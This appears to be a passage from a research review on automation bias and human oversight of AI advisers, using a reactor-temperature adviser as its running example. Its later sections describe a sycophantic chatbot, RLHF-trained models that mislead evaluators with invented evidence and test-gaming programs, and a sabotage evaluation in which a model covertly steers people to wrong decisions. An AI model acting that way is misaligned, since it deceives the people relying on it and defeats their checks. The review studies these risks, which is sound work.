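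The operators' ratings are harder to interpret. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserve more weight because they bear directly on the lumberjack effect, and Endsley agrees. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation could explain the ratings. People judge their own situation awareness poorly, but these operators rated how hard the procedures were to carry out, which people can probably judge better.

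Endsley also suggests that the crews had no competing tasks and would have expected a stuck valve after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the crews had to handle several developing problems at once. The crews also did not all learn the remedy. Some found the block valve, others tried less productive approaches, and some could not solve the scenario.

Last, she argues that accidents show the effect in experienced operators. Of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, she attributes 58 percent to reduced situation awareness. This list shows that experts can lose track of what automation is doing, but it cannot show that this happens more often with more automation, because it leaves out the flights on which highly automated systems worked or crews recovered from a failure.

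### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson later argued that the definition of automation failure should cover more than a breakdown of the aid itself. They proposed a classification, which *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) summarises as three kinds of automation-related failure and a separate category for human and organisational slips. For an AI that advises on a reactor's temperature, the categories might look like this:

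| Category | What goes wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | One part of the automation breaks or has a fault | A programming error reverses the sign of a recommended change |
| Systemic failure | Equipment, logic or functions work badly together | A faulty thermometer leads a sound adviser to recommend more heat |
| Interaction breakdown | Operators cannot see what the automation is doing or aiming at | The adviser maximises this week's output while the operator thinks it is protecting the catalyst |
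| Human or organisational slip | Training, workload or policy leads people to misuse the automation | A shift uses the adviser during a start-up, for which nobody has tested it |

The Boeing 737 MAX had a systemic failure. Its MCAS software was programmed to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall, and it worked as programmed in two fatal crashes. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that the sensor reading was wrong from the start of both flights, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person who could see both the reading and the normal climb would have suspected the sensor, but the pilots' instruments did not show the reading.

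Van Paassen and colleagues also propose their own classification of failures, based on how they arise. Its four categories are basic faults in sensors, hardware or power; automation that works as programmed in a situation its designers did not foresee; poor coordination with the operator; and interference between several automatic functions. If an adviser trained only on steady running gave bad advice during a start-up, the failure would belong to the second category, and replacing the adviser's sensors would not help.

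Experiments rarely use systemic failures. In a review of 164 studies, Kanaan and Donmez found only two driving experiments with systemic failures. Most of the failures they classified involved automation that unexpectedly changed its mode of operation. Skraaning and Jamieson have started to study at Halden how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

Endsley doubts that the categories will predict how people respond, since nobody has shown that operators react differently to each one. For advice whose outcomes are hard to test, a more useful distinction might be whether the crew has any evidence that could expose the error. This can vary within a category. For example, the crew can catch the systemic failure in the table if a second thermometer disagrees with the faulty one, but may have no evidence of it if the reactor has only one thermometer.

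### Approving each step

Automation managed by consent acts only after an operator agrees, as with an AI adviser, while automation managed by exception acts unless an operator objects. Watkins and colleagues report two simulator studies in which participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and followed emergency procedures. The programme recruits novices as well as people with nuclear experience, so its results may not apply to licensed operators.

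Management by exception, in which the automation proceeds unless the operator stops it, did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it increased workload and time pressure, particularly on simpler tasks. Participants responded faster with it in some tasks but not in others. The extra pressure may arise because an operator who wants to stop an automatic step has to decide before it happens, while a step that needs consent does not start until the operator approves it.

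Overall, ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Participants' general attitude to automation, measured before the task, predicted how they used and judged it. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) also name miscalibrated trust and loss of situation awareness as possible drawbacks of automation in nuclear plants.

### Whether expertise, crews and procedures catch wrong advice

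These nuclear simulator studies varied how much the automation did, how hard the work was, or how the control room presented information and divided tasks. None compared correct with incorrect advice, so they do not show how often licensed crews would accept a wrong recommendation, especially one that the instruments did not contradict.

Licensed crews met the same kind of fault in four scenarios, a stuck valve that was visibly open, and some still failed to solve the problem. This suggests that expertise has limits, but without a comparison group of novices, it is impossible to tell how much the crews' training helped.

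A crew should catch more wrong recommendations than a single operator if its members check independently. If each of three operators has a 50 percent chance of noticing that a recommendation is wrong, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will. But the chance stays close to 50 percent if all three rely on the same display, or if two leave the checking to the third. The 2010 review of complacency and automation bias found that teams were susceptible too, so a plant should not assume that its operators check independently.

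Written procedures can expose some wrong advice. An operator who knows the next step is to close a block valve can see that a recommendation to do something else needs explaining. This protection is strongest where engineers have already worked out the right action. If a reactor's procedures allow any temperature from 490 to 520 °C, advice to raise it from 500 to 510 °C complies with them even if the change would ruin the catalyst.

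A direct test would give crews a false recommendation and record whether they followed it. If eight crews took part and all rejected it, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such crews that would follow it would still be about 31 percent. Lowering the bound to 10 percent would require 29 crews, or 87 operators in crews of three, all rejecting the recommendation. Researchers could test the same eight crews repeatedly only if the crews never found out that the advice had been wrong, because a crew that discovered one false recommendation would probably check the next more carefully, as the AutoCAMS students did.

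## Experiments in which people never learn who was right

In the AutoCAMS experiments, participants soon learned whether a repair had worked. Other experimenters have not told participants the right answers, so participants have to judge the aid by whatever else they can see, as an operator choosing a catalyst temperature does. The tasks in these experiments have little to do with industrial plants, and most participants are members of the public who take part online for small payments.

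### Judging an aid by how often it agrees

Even without learning the right answer, people can see whether an aid agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use that agreement to judge the aid. Participants read profiles of two people who had met at a real speed-dating event and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. The researchers knew the right answers but did not reveal them.

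The first experiment had 301 participants. For the first 20 cases, the researchers chose ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and on which at least 80 percent had given the same answer. Each participant saw one of three versions of the model, which matched the majority's answer in 40, 70 or 100 percent of these cases. All three were right in 14 of the 20. Everyone then received the same ten harder cases with the same advice, so any difference in reliance had to come from how often the model had matched the majority earlier.

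People followed the model more on the harder cases if it had agreed with them more on earlier ones. The switch fraction (how often people dropped their own answer for the model's) was about half a standard deviation higher at the highest level of agreement than at the lowest. Reliance rose whether the model was right or wrong. Participants also rated the more agreeable versions as more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three versions were equally accurate.

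The experiment's design shows how badly this can mislead people. The majority was wrong in six of the 20 cases, and the version that always matched the majority made the same six mistakes, so it could not correct anyone who answered as most people did. The version that matched in 40 percent of cases was right in all six of those cases but wrong in six others. People relied on this version least, although it was the only one that could have corrected all of the majority's mistakes. To benefit from it, they would have had to work out which disagreements to heed.

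#### What a summary score changed

In the second experiment, 466 people went through the same cases, but after the first 20 the researchers told them the model's overall accuracy on those cases, which was either 50 or 80 percent. The model had agreed with the majority in either 50 or 80 percent of them. Reliance now depended on the stated accuracy, and agreement had no significant effect of its own. Among people told that the model was 80 percent accurate, those it had agreed with less often seemed to follow it more, though the difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who have often disagreed with a model and then learn that it was usually right may start to doubt their own ability.

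A single number was therefore enough to override the impression people had formed over 20 cases. But people also relied on that number for the ten harder cases, where every version gave identical advice and the "80 percent" model was no better than the "50 percent" one. An operator would make the same mistake by using an adviser's record on feed rates to judge its advice on temperature.

#### Agreement when people are unsure

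Participants in the third experiment again received no information about performance. The model's accuracy and its intended level of agreement with participants were the same for everyone, but the experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with it. People who had mostly agreed with the model on cases where they felt sure relied on it less after confident disagreements than after unsure ones. For people who had mostly agreed with it on cases where they felt unsure, confident disagreements made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed even when the model disagrees with them on something they are sure of.

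This result is less secure than the first two. Actual agreement differed between the groups, so the researchers analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model in at most eight of 12 cases. Choosing participants by what happened during the experiment weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a person chooses between two answers and is right with probability h, and an adviser is right with probability m. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

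agreement = h·m + (1 − h)(1 − m) = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)·m

If a person is right with probability h, each percentage point of the adviser's accuracy adds only 2h − 1 percentage points of agreement between them. For someone who is right 70 percent of the time, that is 0.4 of a point. That person agrees with a 90 percent accurate adviser in 66 percent of cases, and with a 60 percent accurate one in 54 percent.

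The table shows how many cases a person would need to tell these two advisers apart by agreement alone, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. Someone who could see the outcomes would need about 20.

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate adviser | Agreement with a 60% accurate adviser | Cases needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% | about 36 |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | about 180 |
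| 60% | 58% | 52% | about 740 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 40% | 42% | 48% | about 740, and the better adviser agrees less |

Even with enough cases, people must know their own accuracy to judge an adviser's accuracy from how often they agree with it. If a person is right 90 percent of the time, agreement in 60 percent of cases implies that the adviser is about 63 percent accurate. If the person is right 70 percent of the time, the same agreement implies 75 percent accuracy, and if the person is right 60 percent of the time, it implies a perfect adviser.

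It makes some sense, then, for people to judge the adviser only on cases where they feel sure of their own answers, because they should be right more often there. This works if people are more accurate when they are more confident. It also means judging the adviser on easy cases, while people mostly want advice on hard ones.

Shared errors do more damage. If s is the share of cases in which both are wrong, then without assuming independence

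agreement = h + m − 1 + 2s

Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time, and an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time makes all of that person's mistakes plus some others. Both are right in 60 percent of cases and both are wrong in 30 percent (s = 0.3), so they agree in 90 percent. The person would agree with a 90 percent accurate adviser whose errors are independent in only 66 percent of cases. A person who judged advisers by agreement would therefore choose the worse one, and seeing more cases would make them more confident in that choice.

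In a control room, the operator and the adviser are likely to make some of the same errors, because they often read the same sensors. An adviser trained on the operators' past decisions may also have learned their bad habits.

### What happens when some people do see the outcomes

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of hiding outcomes by randomly assigning participants to see them or not. The 493 participants predicted from short profiles whether people sentenced by a court would be arrested again within three years. In the first 15 cases, one group learned the outcome after each case and the other did not. The researchers also made the algorithm's prediction match the participant's in one, five or nine of the ten hardest of these cases, by switching between two equally accurate models that contradicted each other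 on them. Nobody saw outcomes in the next 15 cases.

Agreeing with the algorithm made people more confident in their own predictions, but only when they didn't see outcomes. Going from one matching prediction to five raised confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and going from five to nine may have added another 0.17. On the hard cases, participants were right only 45 percent of the time, so agreement with the algorithm gave them practically no reason to be more confident.

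The effect on reliance was much smaller. When outcomes were hidden, people relied on the algorithm somewhat more on hard cases after five matches than after one, but nine matches brought no further increase. This looks different from Lu and Yin's first experiment, perhaps because the matches came on cases where people were unsure, and because the researchers had told everyone that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which already gave people some information about its performance. Fogliato and colleagues could also easily have missed small effects, since each of the 18 combinations of conditions had only about 27 people.

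Seeing outcomes had a clearer effect, making people follow the algorithm less afterwards. In the group with the fewest matches, for example, final answers agreed with the algorithm in 66 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent among people who had seen no outcomes.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found an effect in the same direction. In their experiment, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it, and 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases, either alone or with one of five versions of an algorithmic aid. One version revealed the outcome after every estimate. Its users matched the algorithm's estimates least often, and they were less accurate than people who saw only the algorithm's estimate. When judging defendants, they did no better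 than people with no aid.

The outcomes seem to have misled participants. A borrower either defaults or does not, while the best estimate beforehand may be 30 percent. After seeing their first outcome, many participants began to give estimates at or near 0 or 100 percent. In the task with defendants, the share of estimates that matched the algorithm's fell from 43 percent on the first case to an average of 26 percent on the rest.

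In both studies, people relied more on the aid when they never saw outcomes. Whether that is over-reliance depends on how accurate the aid is. Green and Chen's algorithm was more accurate than their participants, and groups that followed it more often made better estimates. Both studies used algorithms that are frequently wrong about individual people, so anyone who saw outcomes soon saw errors. If an adviser is right 99 times in 100, people who see outcomes will mostly see that its advice was right, and hiding outcomes might reduce reliance instead.

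#### Knowing how good anyone is

At the end, Green and Chen asked participants how confident they were in their own decisions and how accurate they thought the algorithm was. Neither rating rose with actual accuracy in either task, under any version of the aid, even the one that revealed every outcome. In a few groups, people who had seen the algorithm do worse rated it higher.

The finding about the algorithm is weaker than it sounds, because everyone used the same algorithm for a given task. Its accuracy differed between participants only because each saw a different random set of 40 cases, and few people could be expected to notice differences that small. The finding about people's own accuracy is more troubling for anyone who judges an aid by how often it agrees with them, because that method fails if they do not know how often they are right.

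### Difficult decisions and repeated use

In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, a position paper about their own earlier studies, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) describe two studies with different tasks in which participants could often rely appropriately on AI recommendations for easy decisions but became much more over-reliant on difficult ones. They think this happens because a recommendation does little to help uncertain people understand the decision, so they have little choice but to accept it.

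In another of these studies, over-reliance grew as people kept using the AI, even when sessions were short and spread over a longer period, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The AutoCAMS students, by contrast, followed a false diagnosis about as often after 20 correct ones as after five, but that was within a single session. Zhang and Reicherts give no effect sizes and do not say whether participants learned the outcomes, so their summary supports little beyond the direction of the two effects. Both effects are bad for the reactor, where the question of catalyst temperature is hard and comes up again for years.

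An adviser could flag its doubtful answers so that people concentrate on those. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how much people add in such cases. They assembled 1,886 questions on factual knowledge, long documents, reasoning and deception, and compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 members of the public. They then picked out the questions on which the model was least sure.

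On 122 of those questions, people working alone were right 28.4 percent of the time, and the AI was right 37.7 percent of the time. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, their accuracy rose to 38.3 percent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points on the others, an increase that chance could explain. The questions the AI had answered correctly made up 38 percent of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. People mostly adopted the AI's correct answers and seldom corrected its wrong ones. They also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

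The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. On the questions about deception, it did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. On the wider set of questions, most people were right and the AI was wrong in only 8.9 percent of cases. The best rule for using confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the people's raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

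### When the adviser learns from the people it advises

In all of these experiments the adviser stayed the same. In a plant, engineers will retrain the adviser from time to time, and if nobody knows the right answers, they may use the operators' decisions as training data. Those decisions reflect the previous version's advice.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, worked out where this leads. Let u be the quality of a model's advice, measured against the truth, and let Δ(u) be the quality of the decisions that people make with that advice. If the next model copies those decisions perfectly, then

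uₜ₊₁ = Δ(uₜ)

and the process settles wherever Δ(u) = u. If people improve on the advice, each model is better than the last. If they make it worse, each model is worse. There can be several levels at which the process settles, and some may be poor. The company can't tell which one it has reached, because it can only measure how closely the model matches people's decisions, and at every such level the match is complete.

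Suppose an adviser starts at 90 percent of the best possible quality, while operators who have lost practice would reach only 80 percent alone. If advice moves their decisions four-fifths of the way from their own level to the adviser's, they reach 88 percent. The next adviser starts at 88 percent, and the operators reach 86.4 percent with it and 85.1 percent with the one after, as quality keeps falling toward 80 percent. The gap between advice and decisions shrinks from 2 points to 1.6 and then 1.3, so in the records, each version would appear to fit its operators better than the last.

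Sühr and colleagues tested the idea on the knapsack problem, in which people choose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to make the most valuable load under a weight limit. People find this hard, but a computer can calculate the best load, so every choice can be scored. The researchers analysed data from 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study. Some worked without advice, and others saw recommendations from one of six models trained to imitate human choices. The models' average scores ranged from 72 to 92 percent of the best possible value.

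People with the weakest model reached 89.4 percent, far above the model's own 72 percent. This was slightly below the 90.9 percent that people reached without advice, but chance could explain that difference. People with the best model reached 92.6 percent. Repeated retraining that starts with any model in this range should therefore settle at about 92 percent, a little above what people achieve alone.

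The experiment did not produce the downward spiral, which remains a theoretical possibility. The researchers did not run the full process. They gave each participant one fixed model and inferred the path from the six results, assuming that each new model would copy people's decisions perfectly. In the knapsack problem, participants could also see the value of both their own load and the recommended one, an advantage that operators lack. Some still submitted a load worth less than the recommendation, and they lost more value by doing so as the models improved. If everyone had submitted the better of the two loads, the process would have settled at a higher level.

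### From online participants to trained operators

The same calculation of how informative agreement is applies to anyone, but the inputs will differ. Operators who know their plant well may be right much more often than someone guessing about a stranger's date, which would make an adviser's agreement more informative. But operators can learn how good their own judgment is only where outcomes are visible, as with feed rates. Agreement also becomes less informative the more the operators and the adviser rely on the same sources, such as sensors and plant records.

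Operators may behave differently from these participants, because they answer for the plant and may take more care than people paid a few dollars for a session. Larger bonuses did not improve people's choices in the knapsack study, and Fogliato and colleagues found no effect when they changed the rewards for different kinds of correct answer. But these sums were small, so the results are little evidence of how someone acts when a mistake could injure colleagues or end a career.

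The only trained operators in this group of studies are airline pilots, whom Zhang and Reicherts interviewed about AI in the cockpit. The pilots said they would not trust it blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. These are stated intentions rather than measured behavior, but they suggest that professionals also find checking burdensome.

The experiments were also short. Lu and Yin's participants judged at most 30 cases, and Green and Chen's judged 40. An operator who receives one temperature recommendation a day sees more than 700 in two years. If the operator is right 70 percent of the time and the adviser's errors are independent, 700 recommendations are enough to tell a 90 percent accurate adviser from a 60 percent accurate one just by how often the operator and adviser agree. But the operator would have to choose a temperature before reading each recommendation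 and count the matches, and none of these experiments shows whether people would do this.

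## Experiments with wrong or deliberately misleading advice

An adviser could wrongly recommend running the reactor ten degrees hotter for very different reasons. Its model of the catalyst may be out of date, which would be an honest error. It may have agreed with an operator who said a hotter run seemed sensible. Its training may have rewarded recommendations that operators accepted, whether or not they turned out well. Or it may recommend the change to cause a bad decision.

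Any of these causes could produce the same wrong advice, but the cause affects where errors occur. Honest errors can occur anywhere, including where clear evidence contradicts them. An adviser that simply agrees with the operator is wrong whenever the operator is. Training an adviser to give advice that operators accept favours errors they tend to miss. An adviser trying to cause a bad decision would do best to mislead operators about things nobody can check.

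Researchers have tested both wrong and deliberately misleading advice on people, but not in control tasks. The closest task was rerouting simulated flights, but the airline pilots who did it made one decision per case rather than repeated adjustments. The other participants rated patients' records, answered questions about films, debugged machine-learning models, judged a model's answers and programs, or made fictional business decisions.

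### A poor route from a flight planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer that helped them route flights around bad weather. Ten pilots drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that kept turbulence and rain below a chosen limit. The remaining ten had all these functions, and the computer also showed them a suggested route at the start of each case.

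The computer treated weather forecasts as fact, so on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this path, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups this small, chance could easily account for the difference.

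The pilots who took the poor suggestion had considered alternatives first. Nine of the ten who received it automatically worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five and three in the other groups. Several found the better western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third. They then took the eastern route as the remaining option, without considering how far they could trust the forecast there. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route, although a log of his session would have shown him comparing alternatives carefully.

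An easier case shows more clearly how the suggestion affected pilots' thinking. The ten pilots who drew the route leg by leg had to zoom in on the map, where they could see that the shortest path ran close to the forecast storm, and six of them chose to stay farther away. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its suggestion, and most judged it on a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable, so the suggestion did no harm here, but it removed the step at which pilots would have considered that the forecast might be wrong. Layton and colleagues had not predicted this result because they had also overlooked the forecast's uncertainty.

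Pilots without suggestions made other mistakes. In a third case, four of the ten who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Only one of the other 20 pilots did. Hiding the computer's route until the pilot has drawn one may therefore lead to fewer dangerous choices but more wasteful ones.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

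In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey and two colleagues at Ohio State University describe testing people with AI predictions that ranged from very good to very misleading. The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Some cases came with no AI help, while others came with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, or both.

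The study measured performance by how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the best predictions and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones.

A fall of more than 100 percent means that nurses were, on average, less concerned about emergencies than about other cases. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other cases on average, a gap of 3 points. A 60 percent improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, while a 120 percent decline would change it to −0.6.

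The predictions were most misleading on cases that nurses handled easily on their own. Similarly, in the AutoCAMS study, students without an aid could diagnose the fault that the aid got wrong. Adding highlighted vital signs to the predictions made no significant difference, and the highlights alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

If every prediction were either among the best or among the most misleading, the tool would raise average performance as long as fewer than about a third were misleading. Morey and his colleagues argue against using such averages to approve a system, because frequent small gains can hide rare disasters. Morey adds in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that no algorithm will be perfect, so people and the AI together have to cope when the algorithm performs badly.

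They also conclude that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patient and did not simply reduce their effort. That is harder to establish, because a nurse could give the same concern rating after misreading the record or barely looking at it. The participants were also mostly students and rated old records rather than treating anyone. A nurse at the bedside would see the patient get worse and could change their mind.

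### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

An operator with no good reason to choose a particular temperature can leave the setting alone and ask for a test. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people still hold back when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 online participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did.

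When no money depended on the answers, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 percent for people with AI. Some people with AI must therefore have given wrong answers to questions they would have answered correctly without it. One experiment, with 812 participants, also measured confidence.

| Condition | Right answers | Questions declined | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
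|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 17% | 30 |
| AI, no money at stake | 10% | 1% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 21% | 38 |
| AI, money at stake | 17% | 2% | 74 |

Average confidence was close to the share of right answers without AI, but about 60 points too high with it. A right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. At these rates, the average participant would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

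Money made people a little more careful. They asked for advice less often, and in a later experiment with a reminder of the payment before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8 percent of questions instead of 2 percent. People without AI declined 41 percent under the same conditions.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, as a recommendation in a control room might. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1 percent of questions, compared with 35 percent for people without AI. Letting operators decide when to consult an adviser may therefore do little to preserve their willingness to withhold judgment.

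Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants did not know this when they decided. Someone who has usually found AI assistants right could reasonably expect the same with films, and would then be justified in answering more questions and feeling surer. The experiments show how much harm that expectation can do when it is mistaken, but not that participants were careless.

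It is also unclear whether people would decline so rarely if the AI were usually right. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. A better model would have misled participants less often, but it would also have given them more reason to believe its remaining wrong answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Shaw and Nave varied an AI's accuracy without telling participants. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither rewards nor time pressure removed the effect. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people in that research accepted 80 percent of the AI's wrong answers.

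### Advice that agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured how it affects people who are solving a problem. They built two chatbots that differed mainly in whether they supported or corrected a user's mistaken ideas, and gave both to 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning.

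The students had to repair two faulty machine-learning models, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each model contained four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. Each student first wrote down what might be wrong with one model, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with one of the chatbots. They then did the same with the other model and the other chatbot, and the researchers balanced the order across students.

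With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement in the model's score on new data. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5 percent, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the chatbots was statistically significant (p = 0.003), although results varied widely among students.

The researchers also classified each interaction by how the student had used the advice. Students over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot in 47 percent of interactions and on the correcting one in 3 percent. These figures are less reliable than the scores because the lead researcher designed the experiment, ran the sessions and helped classify the interactions.

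Yet 71 percent of the students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated both about equally helpful and reliable. The software could also show them the model's scores after each change, which is feedback that an operator choosing a catalyst temperature lacks. From a poor score, they could tell that a change had not helped, but not that their idea of the problem was wrong.

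Some defences that work against other errors fail against sycophancy. People who judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, as Lu and Yin's participants did, will give a high rating to one that repeats their opinions. The trust region from *Robust Trust* does not help, because it clips extreme reports and a sycophantic report is close to what the person already believes. That model also assumes that the adviser does not know the person's private information.

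In the pilot sessions for the debugging experiment, the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code. They differed when a question revealed a mistaken belief. This suggests that an operator should write down a preferred temperature before reading the recommendation, but not tell the adviser. The precaution would not help if the adviser can infer the preference from the operator's past settings.

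Bo and colleagues made one chatbot sycophantic on purpose, so their results do not show how common sycophancy is. But it does occur in widely used systems. They report that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI partly attributed this to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Training that rewards seeming right

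Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses data such as thumbs-up ratings to train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People can rate only what they can see, so this training may improve how an answer looks without improving the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge a model's work from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version they were judging.

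In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which included running it on their own test cases if they wished. The researchers knew the right answers in both tasks.

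For the reading task, the researchers tried two training signals. One was modeled on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programming, the signal was whether the program passed the two simplest tests in a larger set, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

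| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs that people approved, before training | After | All judgments that were wrong, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 41% | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| Reading, general preferences | 47% | 70% | 41% | 48% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

Training the model raised people's approval of its outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. The approval rates for wrong outputs in the table cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. People also did not put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

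The trained model's arguments had fewer contradictions and included more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied more on running tests. Some of these programs passed every test people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27 percent of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58 percent, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

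Training lowered the chance that a check would find an error, which affects the checking rule. In the reading task with task-specific ratings, people rejected 59 percent of wrong answers before training and 35 percent afterwards. If a check costs 5 and an undetected error costs 1,000, as before, checking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.8 percent before training and 1.4 percent afterwards. Training that makes advice more convincing but no better can therefore lead a sensible operator to check less.

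Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the kind of test that people write, which may have partly built the programming result into the experiment. The evidence for that result is also borderline (p = 0.049) and comes from only ten programmers. But wrong answers also became more convincing in the reading task, even when the reward was based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena that were unrelated to the task.

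The researchers also trained models on the true answers. Those models were correct more often, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often. No such answers exist for advice on catalyst temperature, so engineers might train the adviser on which recommendations operators accepted. If operators always look at the pressure trend before accepting, this training would favour recommendations that look right on that trend.

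A detector that works on deliberately planted flaws may not find errors of this kind. In earlier work, other researchers trained a model to write flawed code on purpose, and a detector that read the model's internal activity could recognise the flawed programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues found that a similar detector did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

Both models in these experiments had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages cannot be applied to current advisers. The mechanism does not depend on model size, though, because it requires only a training signal that misses the same errors as the people who later judge the output.

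### Advice meant to cause a wrong decision

In none of the studies so far did the misleading advice come from an aim to mislead. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) includes an experiment in which the AI's task was to lead people to a wrong decision without arousing suspicion. Participants made fictional business decisions that depended on more information than they could absorb without the model's help. Some worked with a model that pushed hard for the wrong choice, some with models that pushed more subtly, and some with a control model that did not try to influence them. The researchers recorded whether each person decided correctly and how suspicious they found the model.

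People who worked with the most aggressive model made the right decision less often than those who worked with the control model, and they were more suspicious of the model they used. The subtler models had no statistically significant effect on decisions, but the experiment was small and may have missed a modest effect.

Many participants noticed the attempt to mislead them, or found it by checking the model's work against the documents. Others seemed to accept the advice without scepticism. Apathy or too much trust could therefore have produced the wrong decisions, so Anthropic does not attribute them to skilful manipulation. If apathy or too much trust was the cause, the number of people who check the advice may be a better measure of whether people are safe from a misaligned adviser than how clever the adviser's arguments are.

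In Anthropic's experiment, the suspicion that protected people depended on documents they could consult. The reactor operator has no document that gives the right temperature, and an adviser could sabotage the catalyst without pressing hard, because asking for ten degrees more heat is ordinary. But the operator knows the plant and would have months to notice that the recommendations always lean towards more heat, whereas Anthropic's participants were new to both the business and the model.

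### How often models mislead without being told to

Anthropic's experiment measures how well a model can mislead people when that is its task. It gives no evidence of how often a model would mislead them of its own accord. An adviser could be very good at deception and never practise it, or deceive clumsily at every opportunity.

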